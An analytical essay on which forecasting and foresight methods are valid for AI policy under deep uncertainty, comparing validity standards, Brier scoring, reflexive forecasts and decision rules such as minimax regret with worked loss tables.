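# Which forecasting and foresight methods are valid for AI policy under deep uncertainty

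## The policy question and its terms

Forecasting means predicting what will happen, and foresight means describing several things that could happen so that people can plan for them. Governments have used both for decades on subjects such as transport and climate, and they now use them on artificial intelligence, where experts disagree widely. When Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for the think tank RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), some leaders of AI companies expected human-level systems within one to four years, while the median answer in the latest large survey of AI researchers was 2047.

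A government facing this spread has roughly three options. It can wait for better evidence. It can build testing and monitoring capacity now by hiring people who can evaluate AI systems, getting them access to new models before release, and tracking what the models can do. Or it can impose strict licensing now, requiring developers to get permission before training or releasing a system above some threshold.

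### Why the choice depends on speed

Waiting makes sense if AI advances slowly, because the government can learn what the systems do before it writes rules about them, and it loses little in the meantime. If AI advances fast, a dangerous capability can exist before any public body has the staff to recognise it.

The opposite is true of licensing. An early licensing requirement is very useful if dangerous systems are two years away. If they are twenty-five years away, the country bears the burden of licensing throughout that time, and the rules may fit the systems of the 2020s better than the ones that turn out to matter. Sarma and colleagues list the harms premature regulation can do: compliance burdens that large firms carry more easily than start-ups, obstacles to open-source development, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody begins, which is impossible to count.

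The case for investing in testing and monitoring capacity depends least on how fast AI advances. Sarma and colleagues count it among the investments worth making whether transformative AI (AI with effects on society comparable to those of the industrial revolution) arrives in 2030 or 2050. But they concede that on the shortest timelines, much of this preparation would not be ready in time. A testing body without legal powers could also find a dangerous system and still be unable to stop its release.

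The speed of AI development relative to the speed of government matters most. Suppose a testing institute needs three years from its first budget to its first competent evaluation, and a licensing law needs four. Today's decisions then depend heavily on whether dangerous systems are two or six years away, but hardly at all on whether they arrive in 2045 or 2060. The government needs to know whether it has time to change its mind, but it doesn't need the exact date of a particular milestone. In wargames from 2024 that Sarma and colleagues cite, the players' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how much lead time they believed they had and how they defined human-level AI.

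The choice depends on officials' values as well as on speed. Two officials who accept the same forecast can still choose differently if they disagree about whether it is worse to miss a catastrophe or to stifle an industry.

### Forecasts, foresight and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability, that can be checked against later events. "There is a 70 per cent chance that this country requires pre-release testing of AI models by 2030" is a forecast. "AI will change everything" is too vague to be one, because no event could count against it. Foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to inform present decisions, with or without probabilities. Its best-known product is the scenario, a coherent description of one possible future that is meant for planning, not as a prediction.

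In practice, people confuse scenarios with forecasts. A scenario with dates and named events reads like a forecast, and readers may believe it. *Improving the link between the futures field and policymaking* (van Dorsser, Walker and colleagues, 2018) quotes the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong, who warned that people who use scenarios to make forecasts are "likely to be both wrong and convincing."

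Most of what governments hear about the future of AI comes from a handful of methods. Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future, such as growth in the computing power used to train the largest AI systems. Modelling adds assumptions about causes, such as how much faster research goes once AI systems do part of it, which analysts can vary to see how the results change. In a forecasting tournament, many people assign probabilities to the same questions, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. In a survey, experts give dates or probabilities independently. Members of a Delphi panel, who are also experts, answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers before each new round. Participants in a scenario exercise work through a few contrasting futures and consider what they would need to do in each. In a simulated stress test,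 analysts run a proposed policy through hundreds or even millions of computer-generated futures to find those in which it fails.

Several of these methods go back to RAND, which did defence analysis for the United States after the Second World War. Its researchers developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s to pool expertise from different fields. According to *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), Herman Kahn, then at RAND, gave the name "scenarios" to his imaginary accounts by people living in the future. In the early 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell made scenarios a tool of corporate strategy. The Japanese government began large Delphi studies of science and technology in 1970 and repeated them every five years. After Britain's first national foresight exercise in the 1990s, similar programmes became common in Europe and Asia. Foresight specialists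 continued to describe alternative futures, while policy analysts separately built tools for choosing between policies. Van Dorsser and colleagues think the weak link between these two fields is one reason governments so often neglect research on the future.

### Deep uncertainty

The textbook way to decide under uncertainty is to list the possible outcomes of each option, put a probability and a value on each outcome, and take the option with the best average. Lempert and colleagues call this "predict-then-act", and they have no quarrel with it where its assumptions hold. Their definition of deep uncertainty picks out the cases where the assumptions fail. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

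- the conceptual models that describe how the main forces shaping the future relate to one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in those models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

The AI decision meets all three conditions. Researchers disagree about the model, specifically whether present methods will reach human-level ability with more computing power and data or whether that will take a new approach. People who share a model still disagree about its rates and limits. The parties also differ on how much innovation they would give up for a given gain in safety.

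Probabilities count as missing under this definition because people don't agree on them, even though survey respondents and forecasters supply them by the thousand. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risks. This disagreement does little to undermine the view that a decision-maker should simply act on her own best probabilities, which is a serious position, but that view doesn't help a cabinet whose members have different best probabilities.

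Uncertainty also comes in degrees. In the opening chapter of the 2019 handbook *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, Marchau and colleagues set out a scale that goes back to 2003 work by the policy analyst Warren Walker and others. It runs between two unreachable extremes, complete certainty and total ignorance.

| Level | What the analyst can set out | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One clear enough future (the post will come tomorrow) | A single estimate, with a check on small changes in the inputs |
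| 2 | Alternative futures with probabilities (which supermarket queue to join) | The policy with the best expected outcome at an acceptable risk |
| 3 | A few plausible futures without probabilities (an umbrella in the boot of the car) | One fixed policy that does acceptably in most of them |
| 4a | Many plausible futures and many rival models | Prepare, monitor events, adapt the policy |
| 4b | Only that the future is unknown | Prepare, monitor events, adapt the policy |

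Deep uncertainty is Level 4 on this scale, and the AI decision belongs mostly at Level 4a. The lack of agreed probabilities rules out Level 2. Level 3 is more plausible, but a government looking for a policy that survives three or four scenarios would have to trust that those scenarios cover the range of possible futures. Sarma and colleagues find experts divided on three separate questions: how far present methods can go, how quickly the economy will absorb the results, and whether AI systems will speed up AI research itself. Just three positions on each question give 27 combinations, without counting what rival states might do. Level 4b seems too pessimistic, because analysts can describe many of these futures in enough detail to test a policy against them, even if some surprises remain unlisted.

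Some parts of the problem rank lower on the uncertainty scale. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, so estimating next year's figure is an ordinary Level 2 problem. The level also depends on how far ahead the plan looks. In an example from Van Dorsser and colleagues, an airport authority can probably treat a five-year plan as a Level 2 problem but needs other methods for longer horizons. For AI, the period that can be treated this way is likely much shorter than five years.

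Van Dorsser and colleagues use a different version of the scale, in which Level 3 covers any set of plausible futures that one can enumerate and Level 4 begins only where the future is unknown. This moves most of the AI decision down to Level 3 and changes the standard advice from an adaptive policy to a fixed one that works across the scenarios. The 2019 version seems the better guide here, because new evidence about AI arrives every few months and a fixed policy makes no use of it.

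Marchau and colleagues add that methods for deep uncertainty take effort, and are most worthwhile when the policy has many possible forms and the system is too complex for experts to connect policies with results by intuition. The AI decision meets both conditions. A government can mix the three courses and phase them, for example by building testing capacity this year and writing a licensing law that takes effect only if the tests show something specific.

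### Three targets for a forecast

People disagree about dates partly because they are predicting different things. Sarma and colleagues distinguish capability, deployment and transformation. A capability exists once some AI system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms and public bodies have worked that capability into widely used products and routines. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

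The gaps between a technology's arrival, its adoption and its economic effects can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains lagged the first adoption by two to four decades. AI may well move faster, since software spreads over the internet almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch. But reorganising a firm around a chatbot is much harder than signing up for one. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In one survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines able to outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions rather than from considered views about deployment.

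(The review by Sarma and colleagues is a synthesis of other people's work, and language models did most of the drafting, with researchers checking it. The distinction between the three targets doesn't lean on that. The history of electrification is enough to motivate it.)

Forecasts for testing and licensing need to target capability. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous once it exists, even if nobody sells it. Such a capability may come well before human-level AI under any definition, so even a perfect forecast of human-level AI would give a licensing authority the wrong date. Labour policy can follow transformation more closely, because officials can watch wages and employment and respond. But the funds and offices for a retraining programme take years to set up, and sudden automation could displace workers before they are in place.

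A licensing law also needs a line that a court can apply. Training compute, the total computation used to train a model, is attractive because officials can observe it more easily than they can observe ability. Sarma and colleagues still regard it as a crude measure. Equal amounts of compute can produce models of unequal ability, developers can game a threshold, and the figures are often proprietary.

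Which methods are useful also depends on the target. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. The trend in time horizons across successive systems is fairly direct evidence about capability, at least on the kind of software tasks in the tests, and a testing agency can use it to plan. It is poor evidence about when hospitals will let such systems handle patients' records, because that depends on liability law, cost and the willingness of staff to change how they work. The history of electrification gives some indication of how long organisations take to reorganise around a new technology, but none of whether next year's model can break into a bank's computer systems. Surveys of AI researchers are similarly limited, because the respondents know AI research well but have no special knowledge of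 labour markets.

Forecasting platforms can only score questions with checkable answers, so their question writers have to narrow "human-level AI" to something definite. A minister might use the resulting date to schedule money for retraining. But the platform's question probably sets a lower bar than she has in mind, and the effect on jobs will probably lag behind the capability. Either would make the date too early for her purpose.

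## What makes a foresight method valid

Researchers who study the future disagree about how a minister should decide whether to trust a method that gives a date for human-level AI. Some would check whether the method's earlier predictions came true. Others would examine the reasons behind the date, how the organisers ran the exercise, or whether governments that used the method made better decisions. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so the minister has to know which test matters for her decision.

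### Four rival standards

Predictive accuracy is the simplest standard. Its best-known defender is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent twenty years studying who forecasts well and why. A method fails if its forecasts are less accurate than a rival's or than those of a crude rule such as "assume nothing changes". A minister can use a forecaster's record without following the reasoning behind the forecasts. But she has to wait for the outcomes, and she can apply the standard only to claims that events could contradict, so she cannot use it to judge a set of scenarios without probabilities.

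The philosopher Armin Grunwald judges pictures of the future by what analysts can defend today. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* quotes his division of such pictures into knowledge, assumptions that business continues as usual, and assumptions that the analyst has simply "set". In an AI timeline, the past growth of computing power is knowledge, its continued growth is a business-as-usual assumption, and the amount of computing power needed for human-level ability is often an assumption the modeller has set. Critics can examine each part now, without waiting for the predicted date. By this standard, a timeline fails if it depends mainly on parts that nobody can justify, even if the date later turns out to be right.

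Gregor Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, similarly explains how to test claims about what could happen. Analysts verify a possibility, in his sense, by showing that it is consistent with background knowledge, and falsify it by showing that it contradicts that knowledge. He cites climate scientists who discussed several versions of a runaway greenhouse effect and argued that the most extreme ones can be ruled out. A set of scenarios can therefore fail by including something that existing knowledge rules out or by omitting something bad that it allows.

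Verifying that an outcome is possible is difficult. An outcome that appears in a computer simulation is consistent with the simulation, but Betz warns that treating a model of a complex system as a guide to what the system can do requires a further, non-trivial assumption. Analysts will also be unable to verify or falsify many scenarios. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, wanted scientists to report which possibilities have been verified and which have not, instead of labelling every statement "possible". With that information, a government might reasonably prepare first for dangers that analysts have shown to be consistent with what they know, and spend a little on investigating the others.

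Foresight practitioners mostly defend a third standard, the quality of the process. *Criteria to Assess High-Quality Food Systems Foresight in Africa* (2026), a guide from the Forum for Agricultural Research in Africa (FARA), lists nine criteria, among them inclusion, transparency, sound methods, adequate funding, and being embedded in policymaking institutions. In *The role of foresight in public policy*, Galvin (2025) gives this standard a philosophical basis. He argues that foresight has trouble matching the authority of the natural and social sciences, but can gain some authority by borrowing from theories of democratic deliberation, in which people with different views have to give each other reasons. By this standard, an exercise fails if the organisers hide their assumptions, invite only people who already agree, or give critics no chance to object.

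FARA also tells evaluators that they "should never focus on predictive accuracy because the future is unknowable". This is the opposite of Tetlock's view, and it goes too far. Nobody can know in detail what food prices or AI systems will be like in 2050, but many claims in a foresight exercise are about the next two or three years, and those can turn out to be false. An evaluator who never checks them could give high marks to an open, well-funded and inclusive workshop that misled everyone who attended. Still, evaluators have a practical reason to emphasize process. As BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation* points out, they can measure its quality immediately, while its effects on policy may take years to appear.

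Lempert and colleagues, the RAND researchers who criticised "predict-then-act", judge an analysis by whether it helps people find a policy that holds up across many futures. Betz classes their approach as a systematic form of "hypothetical retrospection", which means imagining oneself in each possible future and asking whether today's choice would still look defensible. The analysis fails if the policy fails in a plausible future that the analysts should have included, or if officials would have chosen just as well without it. Even an accurate forecast can fail this test. Sarma and colleagues note that someone who knows an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular course of action would change that chance.

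Governments ultimately want foresight to improve their decisions, but this is the hardest standard to check because nobody sees what the same officials would have decided without the analysis. In practice, they have to rely on the other three standards instead, and the best substitute depends on the claim. A testing agency that buys computers based on next year's expected model sizes needs an accurate number, so it should ask for a track record. A parliamentary committee checking whether a licensing bill covers enough possible futures needs good reasons for including some futures and excluding others. Process is the weakest of the three on its own, because it gives outsiders only some grounds for thinking that errors would have been found.

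### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers "50 per cent" to everything gets 0.25. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports q expects to score p(1 − p) + (q − p)². She controls only the second term, which is smallest when q equals p.

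Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and so on for other probabilities. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts can't help anyone choose a day for a picnic. Her Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.21. A colleague who could tell wet days from dry ones in advance would get a lower score, and the difference would reflect a skill that people value.

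Telling two forecasters apart takes a fair number of questions. Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10 per cent chance and forecaster B gives it 40 per cent.

| Outcome | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Weight of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.81 | 0.36 | 4 to 1 for B |
| The event doesn't happen | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1.5 to 1 for A |

The last column compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to what happened. B gave the event four times the probability that A did (40% against 10%), so if it happens, an observer who started with no preference between them should favor B at odds of 4 to 1. If it doesn't happen, the observer should favor A at odds of only 1.5 to 1, because A gave that outcome one and a half times the probability that B did (90% against 60%).

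Suppose that A gives each event in a class of independent events a 10 per cent chance, B gives each a 40 per cent chance, and B is right. In a typical run of ten, four events happen, and the odds in favour of B are then 4⁴ ÷ 1.5⁶, or about 22 to 1. On average, about ten resolved questions are enough to reach 20 to 1, which many people would accept as reasonably good evidence. But in about one in six runs of ten questions, no more than two of the events happen, and A comes out ahead despite being wrong.

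The arrival of transformative AI provides only one question for comparing forecasts. If A and B had given those probabilities for its arrival by 2035, the strongest evidence the outcome could provide would be 4 to 1 in favour of B, and it would come too late to prepare. Asking about 2030, 2035 and 2040 separately doesn't help much, since all three answers depend on the same event.

One way round this is to score forecasters on smaller questions about AI that resolve every few months. This gives some evidence, but less than it seems to, because a single breakthrough or a collapse in investment would settle many of those questions in the same direction. Ten of them may provide only as much evidence as three or four independent ones. Skill on these questions may also not transfer to broader ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on whether a system will pass 90 per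 cent on a particular exam by next year but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human beings in general.

### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

All this is even harder for estimates of the chance that AI wipes out humanity, the most disputed numbers in AI policy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on these estimates. They say that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that none of them is available in this case.

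One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past cases, which forecasters call a reference class. Insurers do this with car accidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the answer might vary by 20 per cent or so with the choice of past data, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing the cases is harder in politics. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, a forecaster could have counted failed negotiations, countries withdrawing from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. Tetlock, who gives this example, still thinks the counting is worthwhile. People estimating the risk of human extinction through AI have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. None of these has much bearing on whether anybody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

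A forecaster might instead calculate the risk from a tested model, as scientists can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin world agriculture. AI has no comparable model. Some models rest on a guess that human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain, and on a second guess about how much computation the brain does. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people could control the AI.

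The remaining justification for trusting a forecast is personal judgement backed by a record of good calibration. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best exercise of its kind, high estimates from AI experts and low estimates from skilled forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100. Past success doesn't settle who is right, because nobody has a record of forecasting anything similar. An excellent record on elections, for example, wouldn't make a forecaster's prediction that aliens will land within a year credible.

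Narayanan and Kapoor also compare two hypothetical forecasters. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so she overstates very rare risks by a huge factor. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead, an organiser would need around a trillion questions with the Brier score, or around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more severely. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect this sort of exaggeration from a track record.

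Those totals depend heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and around a hundred thousand questions are enough under either rule. If the organiser asks only about events with a true chance below 1 per cent, around a thousand are enough, which would make for a large but feasible tournament. The missing reference class is a more serious obstacle, because a thousand questions about rare floods and bank failures would not show whether skill at forecasting those events carries over to AI. Wright's review, *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, found fundamental weaknesses in expert judgement, statistical forecasting, Delphi panels and prediction markets when the event is rare and its impact high.

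Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that a state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on openly released AI models would burden identifiable people and companies, who are entitled to a better justification than a panel's probability estimate of, say, 3 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on those.

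The blogger Scott Alexander had defended probabilities for one-off events a few months earlier, in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him about the principle, but their conclusion still has to hold up against his arguments. He argues that numbers are clearer than words. A space agency would act differently on a 5 per cent chance of reaching Mars by 2050 than on a 25 per cent chance, yet "unlikely" covers both. He also argues that numbers from good forecasters are useful. If a well-calibrated team puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17 per cent, an oil trader who uses that figure will do better over the long run than one who picks figures at random. Alexander accepts that questions about AI are murkier and that people should hold their answers more lightly, but he still thinks a probability is the best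 way to state a lightly held opinion.

The oil trader is a weak support for numbers about extinction. The trader profits because the team has answered many comparable questions and somebody has checked the results, and this is exactly what Narayanan and Kapoor say is missing for AI catastrophe. Alexander also says that someone with no knowledge at all should answer 50 per cent. That depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A person who knows nothing could split the future into "AI destroys the world" and "it doesn't", or into destruction, serious damage and no damage, and equal shares would give one half in the first case and one third in the second. According to Betz, most Bayesian statisticians seem to concede that no starting probabilities are free of subjective choice. (Alexander's main point survives this, because he thinks that people do know relevant things about AI, such as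 that most technologies have not destroyed the world.)

Alexander is more convincing when he says that a probability doesn't have to convey how much its author knows. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) argues the opposite by comparing a statistician who calls a coin 50:50 after a hundred flips with a pundit who calls a match 50:50 because the two teams are obscure and have never met. Both forecasts get the same number in probability theory, while possibility theory, an alternative framework, marks the second as a product of ignorance. A government would want to know the difference, because ignorance is a reason to pay for more information and to prefer policies it can reverse. Alexander's answer is that you can always ask how much the forecaster knows. That seems right, provided somebody does ask, and it is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's request that forecasters publish their evidence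 and reasoning along with the number.

Refusing to state a probability leaves an unstated one in the decision. Alexander doesn't spell out this further reply, but it matters more to a government. Suppose a serious AI accident would cost $1 trillion, and a licensing law would cost $20 billion and halve the expected damage. If we compare only costs and benefits, the law is worth having if the chance of the accident is above 4 per cent. A cabinet that rejects the law has acted as though the chance were lower, even if nobody mentioned a number. Not everyone accepts that decisions must work this way. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, for example, recommends choosing whichever option best survives criticism, and some formal decision rules use no probabilities. But a minister who does weigh costs against benefits is implicitly judging whether the chance is above 4 per cent.

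The cabinet can use the same arithmetic to decide what to do with unreliable estimates. Suppose a testing programme costs $100 million and would reduce the damage by a tenth. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the chance of the accident is above 0.1 per cent. If experts' estimates run from 0.5 to 10 per cent, the programme is worthwhile on all of them, so the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. The licensing law is worthwhile on only some of the estimates, so the cabinet would have to know which experts to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that it can't learn this from any track record.

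So they have the stronger argument about expensive restrictions that depend on one contested figure, but they overreach when they claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of catastrophe. As a reader objected in a comment on their essay, the uncertainty applies to their claim too, and it has no better reference class than the claims they reject. They respond that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit freedom, which is a respectable political principle but doesn't reduce the danger. They want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader fairly adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

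### When a forecast changes the outcome

The path of AI depends partly on what people predict about it, because governments and investors act on predictions. Social scientists call this reflexivity. It undermines scoring because a sound forecast can look wrong if people act to prevent what it predicted, and an unsound one can look right if people act to bring it about.

Suppose forecaster B publishes a 40 per cent chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a hospital network next year, while forecaster A says 10 per cent. The health ministry believes B and pays for better defences, and no attack succeeds. A now has the better Brier score, 0.01 against B's 0.16, and had given the actual outcome 1.5 times the probability that B did. Yet B may have been right about the danger, and the warning may be why no attack succeeded. Over many such questions, a tournament would reward people who play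 down preventable dangers.

B could try to allow for the ministry's response by predicting that it will act and publishing 10 per cent as well. But a ministry that reads "10 per cent" may decide it doesn't need to act, and then the figure is too low. In some cases, no published number would be correct once people had reacted to it.

Conditional forecasts deal with part of the problem. A forecaster can give a 40 per cent chance of harm if the ministry does nothing and a 5 per cent chance if it pays for defences. Sarma and colleagues recommend questions of this kind because they show officials what their choices might achieve. But only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because the ministry takes only one of the two actions. Pooling many cases doesn't fully solve this. Ministries tend to act where the danger looks greatest, so the places that did nothing are a poor guide to what would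 have happened without action in the places that acted.

When someone puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5 per cent, it is often unclear how much safety work by companies and governments they are assuming. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that forecasters can estimate the risk from asteroids as if nobody would try to deflect one, which gives a clear baseline for deciding whether to prepare. AI risk has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of making products that people will buy.

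The other standards are better than accuracy for judging warnings, because a critic can ask whether B's reasons were good at the time, and an evaluator can ask whether the ministry chose well. BetterEvaluation counts an outcome avoided as a possible success for foresight, and advises evaluators to look at what didn't happen and to claim a contribution to the result rather than sole credit. But this lets anyone whose predicted disaster doesn't happen say that the warning worked. B's claim would be credible only if B had said in advance how an attack would happen, and investigators found that the new defences blocked attempts of that kind.

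A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Moore's law began as an observation about the steady improvement of computer chips, but the American semiconductor industry came to use it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and companies, investors and governments organised their research and spending around it. Gordon Moore, whom Sarma and colleagues quote, called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep to the curve. The forecast was very useful, but its accuracy doesn't show that extending a trend line would work equally well for a technology whose makers have no shared schedule.

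Forecasts of AI have some of the same effect. Optimistic ones attract money and talented people, and both may speed up the work. The company leaders who expect human-level AI within a few years are also spending heavily to build it. If they turn out to be right, their forecasts will be scored as accurate, but we won't be able to tell from the score alone how much was due to insight and how much to the investment their predictions helped attract.

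## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

A cabinet that cannot agree on whose forecast to believe still has to choose between waiting, building testing capacity and requiring licences. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, some of which need no probabilities. To show how the rules work, the table uses invented losses that combine money, harm and lost innovation in a single unit.

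| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Build capacity | 10 | 12 | 50 | 50 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 25 | 20 | 40 |

Waiting causes no loss if AI advances slowly but is disastrous if it advances rapidly. Building testing capacity causes a loss of 10 even when there is little to test, and it still leaves a loss of 50 under rapid progress, because testers may lack the power to stop a release. Licensing is a heavy burden if progress is slow, but it is worth that burden if progress is rapid.

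### Rules without probabilities

The most cautious rule is to choose the policy with the least bad worst outcome. Licensing can lose at most 40, capacity 50 and waiting 100, so a government following this rule chooses licensing.

A second rule uses regret, which is a policy's loss in a given future minus the loss from the best policy for that future. Waiting is best under slow progress (a loss of 0), capacity under steady progress (12) and licensing under rapid progress (20). Subtracting each of these figures from every loss in its column gives the regrets.

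| Policy | Slow progress | Steady progress | Rapid progress | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 18 | 80 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Strict licensing | 40 | 13 | 0 | 40 |

A government that wants to minimize its largest regret builds capacity. Under the worst-case rule it would choose licensing instead, because that rule compares only the highest cost of each policy, which is 40 units for licensing and 50 for capacity. Costs in better outcomes don't count, so it makes no difference that licensing costs 30 units more than capacity if progress is slow.

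A third rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, scores each policy by a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. The government waits if the worst outcome gets less than a sixth of the weight, builds capacity if it gets between a sixth and a half, and requires licences if it gets more than half. The choice therefore depends mostly on how pessimistic the cabinet is.

None of these rules requires an estimate of how likely each future is, but all of them depend on which futures the analysts include. The next table shows the choice after the analysts drop or add a future. The losses for the two new futures, also invented, are in the order wait, capacity, licensing.

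| Change to the list of futures | Worst-case rule | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Licensing | Capacity |
| Drop slow progress | Licensing | Licensing |
| Drop steady progress | Licensing | Capacity |
| Drop rapid progress | Capacity | Capacity |
| Add a collapse in AI investment (0, 15, 60) | Capacity | Capacity |
| Add runaway progress (200, 150, 90) | Licensing | Licensing |

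An official who removes rapid progress from the list because it seems far-fetched is in effect giving it a probability of zero. If she adds runaway progress, she gives it enough weight to decide the policy on her own, whereas a 1 per cent chance assigned by the cabinet would shift the comparison between capacity and licensing by less than one unit. People who disagree about probabilities therefore end up disagreeing about which scenarios are plausible, and whoever draws up the list can decide the outcome without anybody noticing.

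There is decent support for keeping all three original futures. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They don't say which is most likely. Over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, provided guidance on the report.

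### How good a forecast has to be

Suppose the cabinet is willing to use probabilities after all. Let p be the chance of rapid progress, and split the rest equally between slow and steady. The expected losses are then:

- Wait: 15 + 85p
- Build capacity: 11 + 39p
- Strict licensing: 32.5 − 12.5p

Waiting is always worse than capacity here. Capacity beats licensing when p is below about 42 per cent, the point at which 11 + 39p equals 32.5 − 12.5p.

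| Chance of rapid progress | Wait | Build capacity | Strict licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.3 | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| 30% | 40.5 | 22.7 | 28.8 |
| 35% | 44.8 | 24.7 | 28.1 |
| 60% | 66.0 | 34.4 | 25.0 |

A forecast only has to be good enough to show which side of the threshold the country is on. Two ministers who put the chance at 5 and 35 per cent should vote for the same policy, even though their estimates differ by a factor of seven. Estimates of 30 and 60 per cent differ only by a factor of two, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold and so support different policies. Errors near the threshold also do little harm. If the true chance is 45 per cent and the cabinet believes it is 40, it chooses the wrong policy, but the expected loss is less than two units.

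The figure of 42 per cent is less solid than it looks, because it depends on the equal split. If everyone agrees that progress will be steady whenever it isn't rapid, the threshold falls to 30 per cent, and the minister at 35 per cent should now vote for licensing. If slow progress is the only alternative, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. (Waiting also comes back into contention in that case, and is the best policy while the chance of rapid progress stays below one in six.)

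The threshold also depends on values. An official who cares less about lost innovation might put the loss from licensing under slow progress at 25 instead of 40. Her threshold would then be 32 per cent, and she would choose licensing under the regret rule as well. Before commissioning another forecast, a cabinet should therefore check whether its members disagree about the forecast or about values.

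### What a better forecast is worth

Economists measure the value of information by how much it would reduce the expected loss. If the chance of rapid progress is 30 per cent, building capacity is the best policy, with an expected loss of 22.7 units. A cabinet with perfect foresight would wait in the slow world, build capacity in the steady one and require licences in the rapid one, for an expected loss of 10.2. Perfect foresight would therefore reduce the expected loss by 12.5 units, which is the most any forecasting programme could be worth to this cabinet.

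Learning whether progress will be rapid accounts for 9 units of the saving, and distinguishing slow from steady progress accounts for the other 3.5. A programme that spends half its budget on distinguishing 2045 from 2060 is therefore probably spending it badly.

Forecasts from a modestly skilled team may not improve a decision. Suppose a team correctly predicts whether progress will be rapid 60 per cent of the time, whichever outcome occurs. If it warns of rapid progress, a cabinet that started with an estimate of 30 per cent should raise it to 39 per cent. That is still below the threshold, so the cabinet builds capacity whatever the team tells it. A warning from a team that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise the estimate to 63 per cent. The cabinet would then switch to licensing, and the team's advice would save about 4.2 units on average.

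Gathering information also takes time. The philosopher Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, warns that officials who think they merely lack facts may delay "until we know more", doing society serious harm without reaching a better decision. She adds that the drawbacks of seeking a better forecast may far outweigh the benefits. In the example, if a study takes so long that the cabinet has in effect chosen to wait, the expected loss at 30 per cent is 40.5 units instead of 22.7. This increase of 17.8 units is larger than the reduction even a perfect forecast would have achieved.

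Nordström is pessimistic because facts cannot settle every kind of uncertainty. People may not know what AI could do, what private developers will choose to do, what they themselves value, or even what the decision is about. She concludes that more information will not reduce the uncertainty in AI policy. That seems too strong, because testing can show whether the systems of the next two years can do a particular dangerous thing. But she is right that testing cannot settle how much innovation a cabinet should give up for safety.

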